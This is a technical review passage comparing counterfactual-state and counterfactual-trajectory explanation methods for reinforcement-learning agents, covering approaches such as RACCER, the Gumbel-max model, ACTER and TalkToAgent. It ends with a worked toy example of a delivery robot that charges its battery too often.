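In a sequential task, two states can look almost identical and still be many steps apart. If a wall separates two neighbouring squares, the agent may need a long detour to get from one to the other. States that look very different can also be one step apart, since a single action can change many variables at once. A counterfactual state can therefore closely resemble the actual one but be useless to someone who wants to bring about a different result. *ACTER* (2024) gives the example of a car crash, where the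 explanation that the car would not have crashed in another lane leaves out what the agent should have done to get there.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, replace closeness in features with three measures of the path from the real state to the counterfactual:

- Reachability is the number of actions on the path.
- Fidelity, in their sense, is based on the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself. If it always prefers the blue key, a counterfactual in which it holds the red key says little about its normal behaviour.
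- Stochastic certainty is based on how often the path ends in a state where the agent chooses the desired action, given that the environment is random.

The second measure also penalises long paths, because it multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions. If the agent would choose each of five actions with 90% probability, the probability of the whole path is 59%.

RACCER uses a tree search to look for the best path. It starts from the real state and repeatedly picks a promising or little-explored state, simulates every available action from there, and scores the results. After 300 rounds, it discards the states in which the policy would not choose the desired action and shows the user the best of those that remain.

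The counterfactual is then a state the agent could reach from now on, rather than a different version of the present. Gajcin and Dusparic call this a "prefactual" and compare it to telling a rejected loan applicant that a higher income would lead to approval in future. Several things unrelated to the decision may change on the way to that state.

They compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon, and trees and walls can grow back in its way. In the other, Frozen Lake, the agent may fail to move when on ice. The table shows the results for fully trained agents.

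| Measure | Dragon: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a counterfactual (%) | 100 | 75 | 100 | 81 |
| Valid, of those produced (%) | 58 | 100 | 46 | 100 |
| Realistic, of those produced (%) | 76 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Features changed (%) | 19 | 11 | 61 | 14 |

RACCER's scores are perfect by design because it simulates real transitions and discards invalid states. A fairer comparison counts its missing answers as failures. RACCER then succeeds in 75% of cases with the dragon, compared with 58% for GANterfactual-RL. On Frozen Lake, the rates are 81% and 46% respectively.

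Many of the missing answers concern actions that a well-trained agent would never take. For example, the agent never needs to go left if the dragon is in the rightmost column. Such actions account for 80 of the 123 missing cases with the dragon and 72 of the 77 on Frozen Lake. (The other five are 1.25% of the 400 Frozen Lake cases, not 0.0125% as the paper reports.) But users may well ask why the agent never goes left, and RACCER gives no answer.

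GANterfactual-RL also did very badly on reachability, scoring 0.98 and 1.0 on a scale where 1 is worst. Gajcin and Dusparic gave the worst score to any state they could not find in a search tree starting from the real state. Some of those states may be reachable by paths the tree did not include.

### A test on bike sharing

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* compares GANterfactual-RL with three versions of RACCER in a simulated bike-sharing network. The agent decides how many bikes to move between five stations so that none runs short. Each state has 38 features, including the weather and the number of bikes at each station.

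The two newer versions of RACCER replace the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines sequences of actions and keeps the best. RACCER-Advance changes the actions that follow the current state. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for other actions that would have led to a different decision now. The researchers tested all four methods on 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot.

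| Method | States explained (%) | Plausible (%) | Features changed (%) | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 99 | 82 | 69 | under 0.001 seconds |
| RACCER | 99 | 100 | 31 | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance | 99 | 100 | 57 | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 99 | 100 | 59 | 71 seconds |

GANterfactual-RL is fast only after about 14 hours of training. The RACCER versions need no training, but even the fastest is too slow to give an immediate answer.

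The plausibility test checked only that no station's stored bikes, lent-out bikes or shortage exceeded its capacity. A state could add bikes to the system and still pass, so the true share of plausible states for GANterfactual-RL may be below 82%.

The explanations would also be hard to read. The original RACCER changes the fewest features, but that is still about 12 of the 38 (31%), and GANterfactual-RL changes about 26. A user who sees 12 differences can't tell which of them altered the decision. The decision itself may hardly have changed, because the researchers accepted any other action, such as moving six bikes instead of five. They did not test the explanations on people.

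Taken literally, the paper is wrong to state that earlier counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning had only been applied in simplified environments like grid worlds and Atari games. Samadi and colleagues had used simulated highways and roundabouts in 2023 and 2024, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a highway study by Amitai and colleagues that compares the outcomes of different actions. The abstract more accurately describes existing work as "usually limited to toy examples and benchmarks". The driving simulators are simple too, with cars as coloured rectangles and five actions. Saulières also describes counterfactual methods as under-represented in the field. The bike-sharing test adds a practical task with structured data, but it is still a five-station simulation.

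### Impossible states

Changing one variable but not the others linked to it can produce an impossible state. This is the main objection to counterfactual states, and it also applies to the repair robot example. GANterfactual-RL's failures in the bike-sharing test are of this kind, and the researchers attribute them to the method not accounting for possible causal relationships between features. On the simulated highway, GANterfactual-RL moved cars off the road.

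Even an exact search can run into this problem. In the Taxi example, the robustness region contains only three of the four destinations, so switching to the fourth must change the agent's action, which makes it one of the nearest counterfactuals. The fourth is probably the landmark where the passenger is already waiting, in which case the journey would be over and the agent would have nothing to decide. Explaining that the agent would have acted differently with that destination would describe the policy accurately but would not be useful.

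One solution is to allow only states that the environment can produce, as RACCER does, but this requires a simulator that can start from any state. Another is to update the variables that depend on each changed variable, as Wang and colleagues do, but this requires a causal graph. Either way, the search needs more than the policy, so it loses one of its advantages.

Samadi and colleagues' policy distillation method creates counterfactuals by changing the positions and speeds of cars instead of drawing new pixels, which rules out smudged or half-drawn cars. They claim this guarantees plausible counterfactuals. But the published formula has only two terms, one for reaching the desired action and one for staying close to the original, and neither prevents the search from placing a car off the road or on top of another.

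Elashkin and Grumberg defend the use of states that the agent can't reach, because they want to examine the policy's logic and the policy assigns an action to every state. Their argument is convincing for states that occur in other runs. For example, a taxi can't change its passenger's destination, but it will have other passengers with other destinations, and it is useful to know what the agent does for them. RACCER would exclude such states because no action leads to them. The defence is weaker for states that never occur, which make up 96 of the 500 combinations in Taxi. The agent never trained on them, so its response may be arbitrary and reveal nothing about its normal decisions.

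How strict a method should be about which states it allows therefore depends on the purpose. Steering the agent towards a different action requires a state it can reach, but any state that might occur can help reveal flaws in the policy. Even an unrealistic image can sometimes help, as with the Space Invaders agent whose ship never moved.

### Where the policy changes its mind

A counterfactual state lies just beyond the decision boundary, the point at which the agent would switch from one action to another. This boundary depends on the policy, so you can't find it from a model of the environment.

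Samadi and colleagues used their policy distillation method to compare three driving agents in the same scene, where all three chose to accelerate. The researchers then looked at how short the time until a collision with the car in front had to be before each agent would do something else. One agent switched while that time was still fairly long, whereas another changed lanes only when it was extremely short. A model of the environment would have given the same explanation for all three agents, because the road, the traffic and the chosen action were the same.

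The same is true of an agent at different stages of training. In another Taxi state, the fully trained agent drove south towards its passenger, and its robustness region contained 125 states. Halfway through training, it drove the wrong way, and any change of one unit altered its action. But a large region is not always a good sign. In the pickup example, the untrained agent drove into a wall and had a region of nine states, compared with three for the trained agent. Picking up a passenger is right only in specific circumstances, so the region for that action should be small.

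One counterfactual marks a single point on the boundary. To describe more of it, Samadi and colleagues collected many counterfactuals and fitted a decision tree to them. They give two of the resulting rules for one highway agent, based on the time to a collision with the nearest car on each side and in front:

- If it is below 7.34 on the left, 5.96 in front and 9.64 on the right, move right.
- If it is below 10.48 on the left, 4.23 in front and 3.5 on the right, move left.

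These rules can contradict each other. With times of 5 on the left, 3 in front and 3 on the right, both rules apply, and the agent would have to move left and right at once. The branches of a decision tree can't overlap, so the published rules must leave out some of the conditions. Samadi and colleagues say the rules are considerably simplified.

The boundary also doesn't show why the policy switches where it does. For the agent that crosses the ice, counterfactual states could show how long a detour it would accept, but the user would have to infer that its objectives favour speed. In their survey, Gajcin and Dusparic define some counterfactuals that change the agent's goal instead of its state, but none of the methods tested here produces them.

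## What would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise?

A counterfactual state shows what would have made the agent act differently, but not what would have happened next. A counterfactual trajectory shows both the different action and what follows from it. In the grid world, it might show the agent going round the ice and reaching the blue lock four steps later.

A true counterfactual changes the agent's action but keeps the random draws of the recorded run. Simply putting the agent back in the same state, forcing the other action and running the environment again would make new draws, so ice that broke the first time may hold.

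A fresh simulation is enough to decide what the agent should do next time, because the random events will be different then anyway. Finding out whether a particular decision caused a particular crash requires rerunning the episode with a different decision but the same random events. If the environment has no randomness, the two methods give the same answer.

### Same probabilities, different answers

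*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible next states. The agent took an action that leads to states 1 to 4 with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and it ended in state 2. Under another action, the probabilities would have been 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. A fresh simulation of that other action draws the next state from these probabilities, but a counterfactual also needs a rule for how chance determines the next state.

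A simple rule is to lay the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draw a random number, and pick the state whose stretch contains it. If the states are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the agent ended up in state 2, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, state 3 occupies exactly that stretch, so the agent would certainly have ended up in state 3. But if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, state 4 occupies that stretch, and the agent would certainly have ended up in state 4.

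Both rules reproduce both lists of probabilities exactly. We can't tell which rule is correct by collecting more data, because each recorded step shows the result of only one action, not what another action would have produced with the same luck.

### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag argue that the first of these answers is unreasonable. The other action leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged and makes state 3 less likely, so it is odd that it should turn a 2 into a 3. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability to rule this out. If p is a state's probability under the real action and p′ its probability under the other one, the outcome can change from state i to state j only if

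p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

In words, the other action must favour the new outcome more than it favours the one that occurred.

Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It draws a separate random number gⱼ for every possible next state from the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a long right tail, and picks the state with the highest value of

log pⱼ + gⱼ

This reproduces the transition probabilities of any environment with a finite number of states. To answer a counterfactual question, the method draws many sets of random numbers, keeps those that lead to the state that actually occurred, and reuses them with the other action's probabilities. The table shows each rule's result for the example.

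| Next state | Real action (%) | Other action, fresh simulation (%) | Counterfactual, order 1-2-3-4 (%) | Counterfactual, order 1-2-4-3 (%) | Counterfactual, Gumbel-max (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (what happened) | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 23 |

The Gumbel-max answer looks the most sensible, but it relies on stability, which is an assumption about how chance works. Oberst and Sontag state that data cannot test this assumption.

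The Gumbel-max model gives each next state its own random number, so a recorded step only provides information about states that the real action could have led to. If the other action leads to entirely different states, the counterfactual is identical to a fresh simulation. In the earlier example of two icy squares, the model therefore gives the usual 5% for the second square, as if the outcomes on the two squares were independent. If a warm day had weakened all the ice, the right answer would be much higher, but the model can't represent a shared cause like this unless the weather is part of the state.

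Oberst and Sontag tried the method on a simulated hospital that treats sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They recorded 1,000 patients treated under a nearly optimal policy, hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, and learned a new policy from the remaining data. Two standard methods of estimating a policy's value from recorded data gave the new policy a higher value than the old one, and the counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic, but the new policy was much worse.

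The individual trajectories were more useful. For about 10% of the patients, the record ended in death while the counterfactual usually ended in discharge. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because its inputs didn't include glucose. The counterfactual was useful because a doctor could check it against the patient's chart and spot the mistake.

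### Bounds instead of a single answer

If many noise models fit, one can compute the range of answers they allow. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, do this for each possible transition. In principle, this means considering every way that chance could assign a next state to every combination of state and action. A grid of 16 squares with four actions has 16⁶⁴ such assignments, or about 10⁷⁷. Lally and colleagues prove that the highest and lowest probabilities nevertheless have short formulas, which depend only on the transition probabilities of the real and the alternative action.

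Without further assumptions, the range is often too wide to be useful. In the four-state example, states 2, 3 and 4 could each have a counterfactual probability anywhere from 0% to 100%. Lally and colleagues therefore assume stability and add a second condition, monotonicity. Monotonicity means that observing an outcome can't make it less likely under the other action, and that an outcome that could have happened but didn't can't become more likely. In one of their examples, the Gumbel-max model breaks this condition by raising the probability of such an outcome from 60% to 65%.

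With both assumptions, the formulas give 50–100% for state 2, 0–50% for state 4 and zero for the others. The Gumbel-max figure of 77% lies inside the range for state 2, but so does 55%. For the two icy squares, the range is still 0–100%, because neither assumption applies when the actions lead to different states. This range is fairer than the 5% figure, but too wide to be helpful.

Lally and colleagues argue that their assumptions are not too restrictive, because they barely narrow the ranges. In the more random of two grid worlds, the average width falls only from 0.65 to 0.55. But this average understates the effect of the assumptions, because it leaves out every transition whose upper limit is zero, and stability often sets that limit to zero. In the four-state example, the range for state 3 shrinks from 0–100% to exactly zero, so it would drop out of the average.

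The ranges can also be used to choose better actions. Lally and colleagues look for the policy that does best in the worst case, and compare it with one based on the Gumbel-max model in five environments. On Frozen Lake, the average worst-case return was 37.3 with their policy and 2.6 with the Gumbel-max policy. Their policy should win, since it maximises worst-case return, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on an assumption about luck. Average returns were more mixed. After a disastrous run in the sepsis simulation, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average.

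The transition probabilities themselves usually come from data and are uncertain too. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, replace each one with a confidence interval and extend most of the formulas exactly. (In the remaining cases, the quick formula gives a lower limit that is safe but may be too low.) In a grid world where the better policy's true expected return was 333, the average bounds on its counterfactual return were:

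| Transition probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 |
| Estimated from 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 |
| Estimated from 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 |
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 |

More data narrows the range, but a gap of 138 remains even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities (last row). Only knowing how the environment's randomness works could close it.

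Every noise model that fits the transition probabilities gives the same average counterfactual return over a fair sample of recorded runs. Comparing this average with the policy's true return therefore can't show which of these models is right. In the 2025 paper, both the bounds and the Gumbel-max model pass this test. The models differ only in their counterfactuals for individual runs, which are what an explanation is about.

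### The best alternative with at most k changes

So far the alternative actions were given, but Tsirtsis and colleagues search for them. Their method takes a recorded run with a disappointing total reward and finds the changes to at most k actions that would have raised the expected reward most. It uses the Gumbel-max model for the counterfactual transition probabilities.

Trying every sequence quickly becomes expensive. With 20 steps, 11 possible actions and up to three changes, there are about 1.16 million sequences. The method instead works backwards from the end of the run. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward from state s when r steps and c changes remain. It is the larger of two quantities:

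- Keep the recorded action a: R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c)
- Switch to the best other action b: R(s, b) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

P is the counterfactual probability for that step, given what happened at the same step in the recorded run. With no changes left, only the first option is available. With no steps left, h is zero. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that this dynamic programming procedure finds the best solution. The computation required grows with the square of the number of states, but only in proportion to the number of actions, steps and changes.

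The result is a set of instructions rather than a fixed list of actions, because the best second change may depend on where the first one led. A user may therefore see several explanations of the same run. In an artificial environment, the number of explanations grew rapidly with k when transitions were very random.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also applied the method to records of 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms on a five-point scale, and the action was the choice of one of 11 themes for the weekly session. Changing the themes of up to three sessions would have improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. The researchers conclude that most therapists' choices were almost optimal in retrospect.

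For one patient, the improvement was 9.5%. The method repeatedly suggested replacing sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, especially around the tenth session, when symptoms had begun to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible because restructuring thoughts is very hard for severely depressed patients.

These numbers depend on a model fitted to fewer than 1,400 transitions from 73 patients, or only about 25 for each of the 55 combinations of severity and theme. The therapists also saw much more than a severity score, so the records may be confounded, like those of the doctors who treat severe cases aggressively. Lally and colleagues' intervals would account for the small sample but not for this confounder. The group also found that the Gumbel-max model often underestimates how many changes are needed to reach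 a given reward.

The number of changes needed depends on the desired outcome. In an example from their 2026 paper, an agent in a grid world walked into a fire. Changing one action, so that the agent turned back towards the start, avoided the fire in most counterfactual runs, but the agent never reached the goal. With two changes, it reached the goal in over 60% of runs.

The search finds actions that would have worked better, which is useful for assigning blame or improving a policy. But it does not use the agent's policy, so the agent might never have chosen those actions. It also relies on hindsight, so even a perfect policy can look wrong after bad luck.

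*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (2023) extends the search to states that vary continuously, such as a patient's blood pressure. Its method assumes that small changes have limited effects, which lets the A* search algorithm rule out many sequences without trying them.

### Avoiding a failure

*ACTER* replaces the total reward with a simple test of whether a failure occurred, such as a crash. It then looks for changes to the last few actions that would have prevented it. Like the newer versions of RACCER, it searches with an evolutionary algorithm, which here starts from slightly altered copies of the real sequence and prefers few, small and recent changes. (The printed formula for recency gives every change the same weight, so it must be missing a factor.)

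ACTER also handles randomness more carefully than most simulation methods. A sequence counts as valid only if it avoids the failure under the same random conditions as the recorded run, which makes this test a true counterfactual. ACTER assumes that it can observe and replay these conditions, so it doesn't need a noise model to infer them. It then reruns the sequence in fresh simulations under other random conditions to see how often it would work in general.

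The user still has to decide what counts as luck. In the highway test, the random conditions include the behaviour of the other cars, which the paper treats as independent of the agent. But real drivers react to the cars around them. If the agent had changed lanes, the car behind might have braked, and a replay that holds that car's movements fixed could show a collision that would not have happened.

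Gajcin and Dusparic, who developed ACTER, tested it on 247 crashes, letting it change up to five actions before each crash. It found a valid alternative for 89% of the crashes and changed about one and a half actions on average. The best of five simpler methods, all limited to changing one action, found a valid alternative for 53%. ACTER's alternatives avoided a crash in 85% of the reruns with different traffic.

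In the other test, the agent waters and harvests a tomato plant, and fails if the plant dies. ACTER found an alternative for each of the 62 failures, but it scored zero when the alternatives were rerun with different weather, as did every other method that found any. The paper's claim that ACTER did best on this measure in both environments is therefore wrong. The zero is also strange because, according to the paper, harvesting earlier was often enough to prevent the failure, and that should work in most weather.

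### Continuous actions

Counting changes makes little sense for an insulin pump, where every dose could be slightly different. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* therefore measures how far the doses move:

D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

Here aₜ is the original action, a′ₜ the new one, and δ a small number that prevents division by zero. In the paper's example, an alternative hour of treatment raises the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7 with a distance of 1.13, about the same as changing each of 20 doses by 6%. Because the measure is relative, even a tiny new dose counts as a huge change if the original dose was close to zero.

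The method trains a new policy on a set of recorded runs. The policy earns the usual rewards, minus a penalty at the end of each run for how far its actions are from the recorded ones. Users can also fix what happens in certain states, for example by prescribing a dose when glucose is low.

This is a fresh simulation, because the new run starts from the same state but its random events are drawn again. It can therefore beat the recorded run without better decisions. In Lunar Lander, the method found at least one better run for 81% of the test cases, while simply rerunning the agent's original policy, with no search for better actions, found one for 61%. Each test set had only 12 recorded runs, so the difference amounts to two or three runs per set.

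In AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), lead author Shuyang Dong acknowledges that feedback on the whole trajectory may be too coarse for long tasks. If the penalty comes only at the end, the policy has trouble learning which of many small changes was unnecessary.

### Simulated alternatives side by side

Some methods show the user what the agent avoided instead of looking for a better course of action. Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's sequence with a counterfactual one. Some of them start with an action the user proposes and then let the agent's policy take over.

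In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), Amitai and colleagues present COViz, which shows two short trajectories from the same state, one following the agent's chosen action and one following an alternative. The user has to work out from the difference why the agent chose as it did. To help, COViz can add bars that split the agent's expected reward for each action into parts, such as speed and safety.

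Comparing one run of the agent's action with one run of the alternative can be misleading in a random environment. If the alternative ends in a crash because another driver happened to brake, the user may conclude that the agent avoided a dangerous action. Showing many runs of each would help, as would using the same random draws for both. Starting both runs from the same random seed isn't always enough, because once the runs differ, the same draw can end up deciding different events.

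Another problem is that the two runs may hardly differ. An agent that steps the wrong way on the grid will usually turn back on the next step and arrive two steps late. *TalkToAgent* lets users hold a changed action for a whole period, which makes the consequences easier to see.

TalkToAgent uses language models to choose an explanation method and describe its output. It can explain which state variables influenced an action, and it splits up the expected reward to explain what the agent was trying to achieve. It also answers counterfactual questions, which can change the action, the style of behaviour or the entire policy.

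For a change of style, such as "more conservative", a language model picks a number α and applies it to the recorded actions:

new actionₜ = new actionₜ₋₁ + α (recorded actionₜ − new actionₜ₋₁)

Suppose the agent raised a pump's voltage from 4 to 8 and kept it there. With α = 0.5, the new voltages are 6, 7 and 7.5, so the change is gentler. With α = 1.5, the "aggressive" setting, they are 10, 7 and 8.5. The voltage overshoots 8 and then swings back below it, which may not be what an engineer means by aggressive. The new actions also follow the recorded ones and don't respond to the changed water levels, so they don't show how a more cautious agent would have behaved.

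To show what would have happened under a different policy, TalkToAgent has one language model write the code for a new controller and others check and correct it. In a test with four connected water tanks, it matched 96.7% of questions to the right method. This figure doesn't measure whether its explanations were correct.

CEMA, which Gyevnar and colleagues developed for vehicles in traffic, turns many simulated runs into a ranking of causes. It goes back to a moment before the action and simulates different ways the situation could have developed. It then compares the runs in which the agent takes the action with those in which it doesn't. Differences in the rewards indicate what the agent gains from the action, and differences in the traffic indicate what prompts it. CEMA produces a causal explanation without a causal graph. But if another car usually slows down before it turns, it may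 be hard to tell from the ranking whether the agent is responding to the slowing or the turning.

### What the agent expected to see

All these methods show the user what would have followed another action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) instead start with the action the user expected and generate the situation that should have come before it. They aim to help people who can't retrain an agent but can rearrange its surroundings.

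The agent already has a world model that predicts the next state. The method adds a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action between them. It is trained on the same recorded experience in reverse order. To produce an explanation, the forward model predicts where the expected action would have led, and the reverse model predicts what the world should have looked like beforehand.

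At first sight, this should just lead back to the real state, since that is where the forward prediction began. Bayes' rule shows why it usually doesn't:

P(s | s′, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s) × P(s)

The reverse model assigns higher probability to states s from which action a leads to s′, in which the agent tended to choose a, and which were common in training. The middle factor, π(a | s), is the agent's policy, so if the agent hardly ever took a in states like the real one, the model generates a different state in which the agent did take it.

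Singh and colleagues tested this with an agent that makes coffee in a simple game world. They removed, moved or blocked objects and asked people to find the problem. Because the agent had trained only in fixed layouts, the reverse model could generate little except the original layout, and comparing that layout with the real one revealed the tampering. Their abstract reports that the generated images significantly improved people's understanding of the policy.

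That is a favourable case, because an agent trained in many layouts would have taken the same action in many situations, and the model might generate any of them. The method as described also doesn't run the policy on the generated state to check that the agent would choose the expected action, which counterfactual-state methods can easily do.

### When the agent expects its rewards

An agent's Q-value is a single total, so it hides when the expected rewards come. Towers and colleagues (2024) split this total by future step. Suppose that crossing the ice carries a 5% risk of losing 20 points at once, and earns 10 points for opening the lock three steps later. The detour is safe but takes five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected rewards are:

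| Action | Now | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the ice | −1.0 | 7.3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Go round | 0 | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The totals show only that the agent slightly prefers the ice. The split shows that it accepts an immediate risk to get the reward sooner. The split comes from the agent's own estimates, so it describes what the agent expects, which may differ from what would happen.

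TalkToAgent produces a similar split by simulating the future and adding up the rewards at each step. It uses simulation because the approach of Towers and colleagues requires retraining the agent. The simulated split shows the rewards the environment would give, so comparing it with the rewards the agent expects could reveal where those expectations are wrong.

### What the methods need, and how errors grow

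None of these methods needs a causal graph of the individual state variables. Those that account for luck use only the basic structure of a Markov decision process.

| Method | What it needs | Does it keep the recorded luck? |
|---|---|---|
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Transition probabilities and the Gumbel-max model | Yes, if the model is right |
| Lally and colleagues | Transition probabilities, or intervals for them | Yes, as a range |
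| *ACTER* | A simulator that can replay random conditions | Yes |
| Continuous-action method | A simulator to train in | No |
| COViz and *TalkToAgent* | A simulator | Only if both runs share their random draws |
| CEMA | A simulator or another model that predicts the future | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Learned forward and reverse models | No |
| Towers and colleagues | A retrained agent | No, it gives expectations |

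With an exact simulator, simulating a longer trajectory adds no model error, but the possible outcomes spread out, so a reliable comparison takes more runs. With a learned model, errors can also build up because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If the model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it gets an entire 20-step trajectory right 67% of the time and a 50-step one only 36% of the time. An alternative action makes errors more likely because it may lead to states that were rare in the training data.

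Bounds widen over longer sequences for a similar reason. Lally and colleagues warn that loose bounds on single transitions compound over several steps. When the bounds become too wide to guarantee an improvement, their policy tends to stay with the recorded actions.

Keeping the luck from the recorded run also becomes less useful over time. Once the alternative run has moved far from the recorded one, the two may have no possible next states in common. When that happens, the Gumbel-max model effectively starts a fresh simulation, but the user still sees a single trajectory labelled as a counterfactual.

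Singh and colleagues avoid long predictions by going one step forward and one step back. Towers and colleagues don't simulate, but an estimate of a reward 50 steps away still depends on everything the agent might do before then. The searches for better actions were mostly tested on short sequences: five driving decisions in ACTER, 20 steps in the continuous-action method, and at most 20 therapy sessions.

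## When do the two kinds of explanation disagree about the same decision?

Published work rarely compares the two kinds of explanation for one decision. Wang and colleagues do so briefly for the agent that waters a crop. According to an action influence model, the agent waters the crop to make it heavier and so increase the yield. They object that this chain omits humidity and solar radiation, which their own scores cover. But both explanations can be correct, because the chain describes what watering achieves and the scores describe what the policy responds to.

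These differences are easier to judge when we know the right answer in advance. The delivery robot below is a made-up example, simple enough that we can work out every explanation by hand.

### A robot that charges too often

The robot waits at a depot with a parcel. Its state is its battery level, from 0 to 10, and it has two actions:

- Charging adds 3 units to the battery.
- Going uses 4 units. The trip succeeds if the battery has at least 4 units at the start. Otherwise the robot gets stranded.

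The robot loses 1 point per step, earns 10 for a delivery, and loses 20 if it gets stranded. Its policy is to charge whenever the battery is below 5, a threshold one unit higher than necessary. On its way to the depot, the robot also took a detour that used 2 units.

At battery 3, charging and then going earns −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 points, while going at once earns −1 − 20 = −21. At battery 4, charging first still earns 8, but going at once earns −1 + 10 = 9. The robot charges in both cases, and the explanations are as follows:

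| Explanation | Question it answers | Battery 3 | Battery 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward causal chain | What does charging lead to? | Battery rises to 6, then a delivery | Battery rises to 7, then a delivery |
| Counterfactual state | When would the robot have gone instead? | At battery 5 | At battery 5 |
| Counterfactual trajectory | What would have happened if it had gone at once? | Stranded, for −21 points instead of 8 | A delivery, for 9 points instead of 8 |
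| Backward account | How did it come to need charging, by its own rule? | Without the detour, it would have had 5 units and gone | Without the detour, it would have had 6 units and gone |

At battery 3, all four explanations support charging. At battery 4, they are all still true, but only the counterfactual trajectory shows that the robot lost a point by charging.

The forward chain hides the mistake because it traces a route from the action to the reward without checking whether the reward depended on the action. A "why not go?" question could reveal the mistake if the causal model's equations are right. Yu and colleagues' method would simulate both actions and show that both end in a delivery, one of them a step sooner. The sentence template that Madumal and colleagues used for StarCraft II would not help, because it assumes that the agent chose the better action. For the robot, it would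 say that charging is more desirable because it gives more battery, and the goal is to deliver the parcel.

The counterfactual state shows the policy's threshold, but not whether the threshold makes sense. A user who knows that a trip needs 4 units could notice that the policy requires one more than that, even at battery 3, where charging was right. A user who doesn't know how much a trip needs might conclude that it needs 5.

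The counterfactual trajectory has the opposite limitation. If allowed to change one action, Tsirtsis and colleagues' method would replace the charge at battery 4 and leave the run at battery 3 alone. But the user would not learn the threshold, so they could not tell where else the robot makes the same mistake, such as when it starts at battery 1, charges to 4, which is enough, and then charges again.

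The backward account answers the question "What needed to be different in the past?", which *RACCER-Rewind* addresses in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*. The detour explains why the battery was low. At battery 4, however, blaming the detour for the lost point would be wrong, because the robot still had enough charge to go.

Importance scores can be misleading here too. Suppose we count charging as 0 and going as 1, and nudge the battery by one unit in each direction, as Wang and colleagues' method does. At battery 3, neither nudge changes the action, so the battery's importance is zero. At battery 4, only the upward nudge changes the action, so the battery's importance is 0.5, the average of the two changes. The battery therefore scores lower where the robot needed to charge than where it didn't. The variant based on expected returns gives the same two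 scores.

### Two reasons, each enough on its own

The example can also include a storm warning that lasts for one step. The policy always charges during a warning, although storms have no effect on trips here. At battery 4 with a warning, no single change to the present state makes the robot go. If someone cancelled the warning, it would still charge because its battery is below 5, and if the battery were at 5, it would still charge because of the warning.

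*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) discusses this pattern, called overdetermination, and a related one called preemption. In preemption, two causes could each have produced the outcome, but one prevents the other from operating. The robot would be a case of preemption if its program checked for a warning first and skipped the battery check when it found one. A program that checked the battery first would choose the same action in every state, so a method that only runs the policy and records its actions can't identify which reason determined the action.

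The formal definitions of actual cause deal with the tie by counting both the low battery and the warning as causes. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) takes another approach, developed for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. It defines a sufficient reason as a minimal set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are. The robot's decision has two sufficient reasons, "the battery is below 5" and "there is a warning".

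Darwiche and Hirth allow an unqualified "because" only when a decision has exactly one sufficient reason, so it would be wrong to say simply that the robot charged because its battery was low. They do allow statements of the form "even if … because …". The robot would have charged even if there had been no warning, because its battery was below 5. It would also have charged even if its battery had been at 5 or more, because there was a warning. Together, these two statements explain the decision completely.

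In *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024) generate "even if" explanations for agents. One algorithm looks for changes to past actions that would have led to the same decision, and the other looks for future ones. They cite psychological research by McCloy and Byrne, who found that "even if" statements make an outcome seem more correct and harder to change. That impression would be wrong at battery 4, where charging was unnecessary and a different threshold would have avoided it.

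A search for a counterfactual state also works when a decision has two reasons, as long as the search can change more than one variable. The exact search of Elashkin and Grumberg would find the nearest state in which the robot goes, which has battery 5 and no warning. That answer alone could suggest that the robot charged only because both conditions held. The robustness region shows that either condition alone was enough, because it includes both the state with battery 5 and a warning and the state with battery 4 and no warning.

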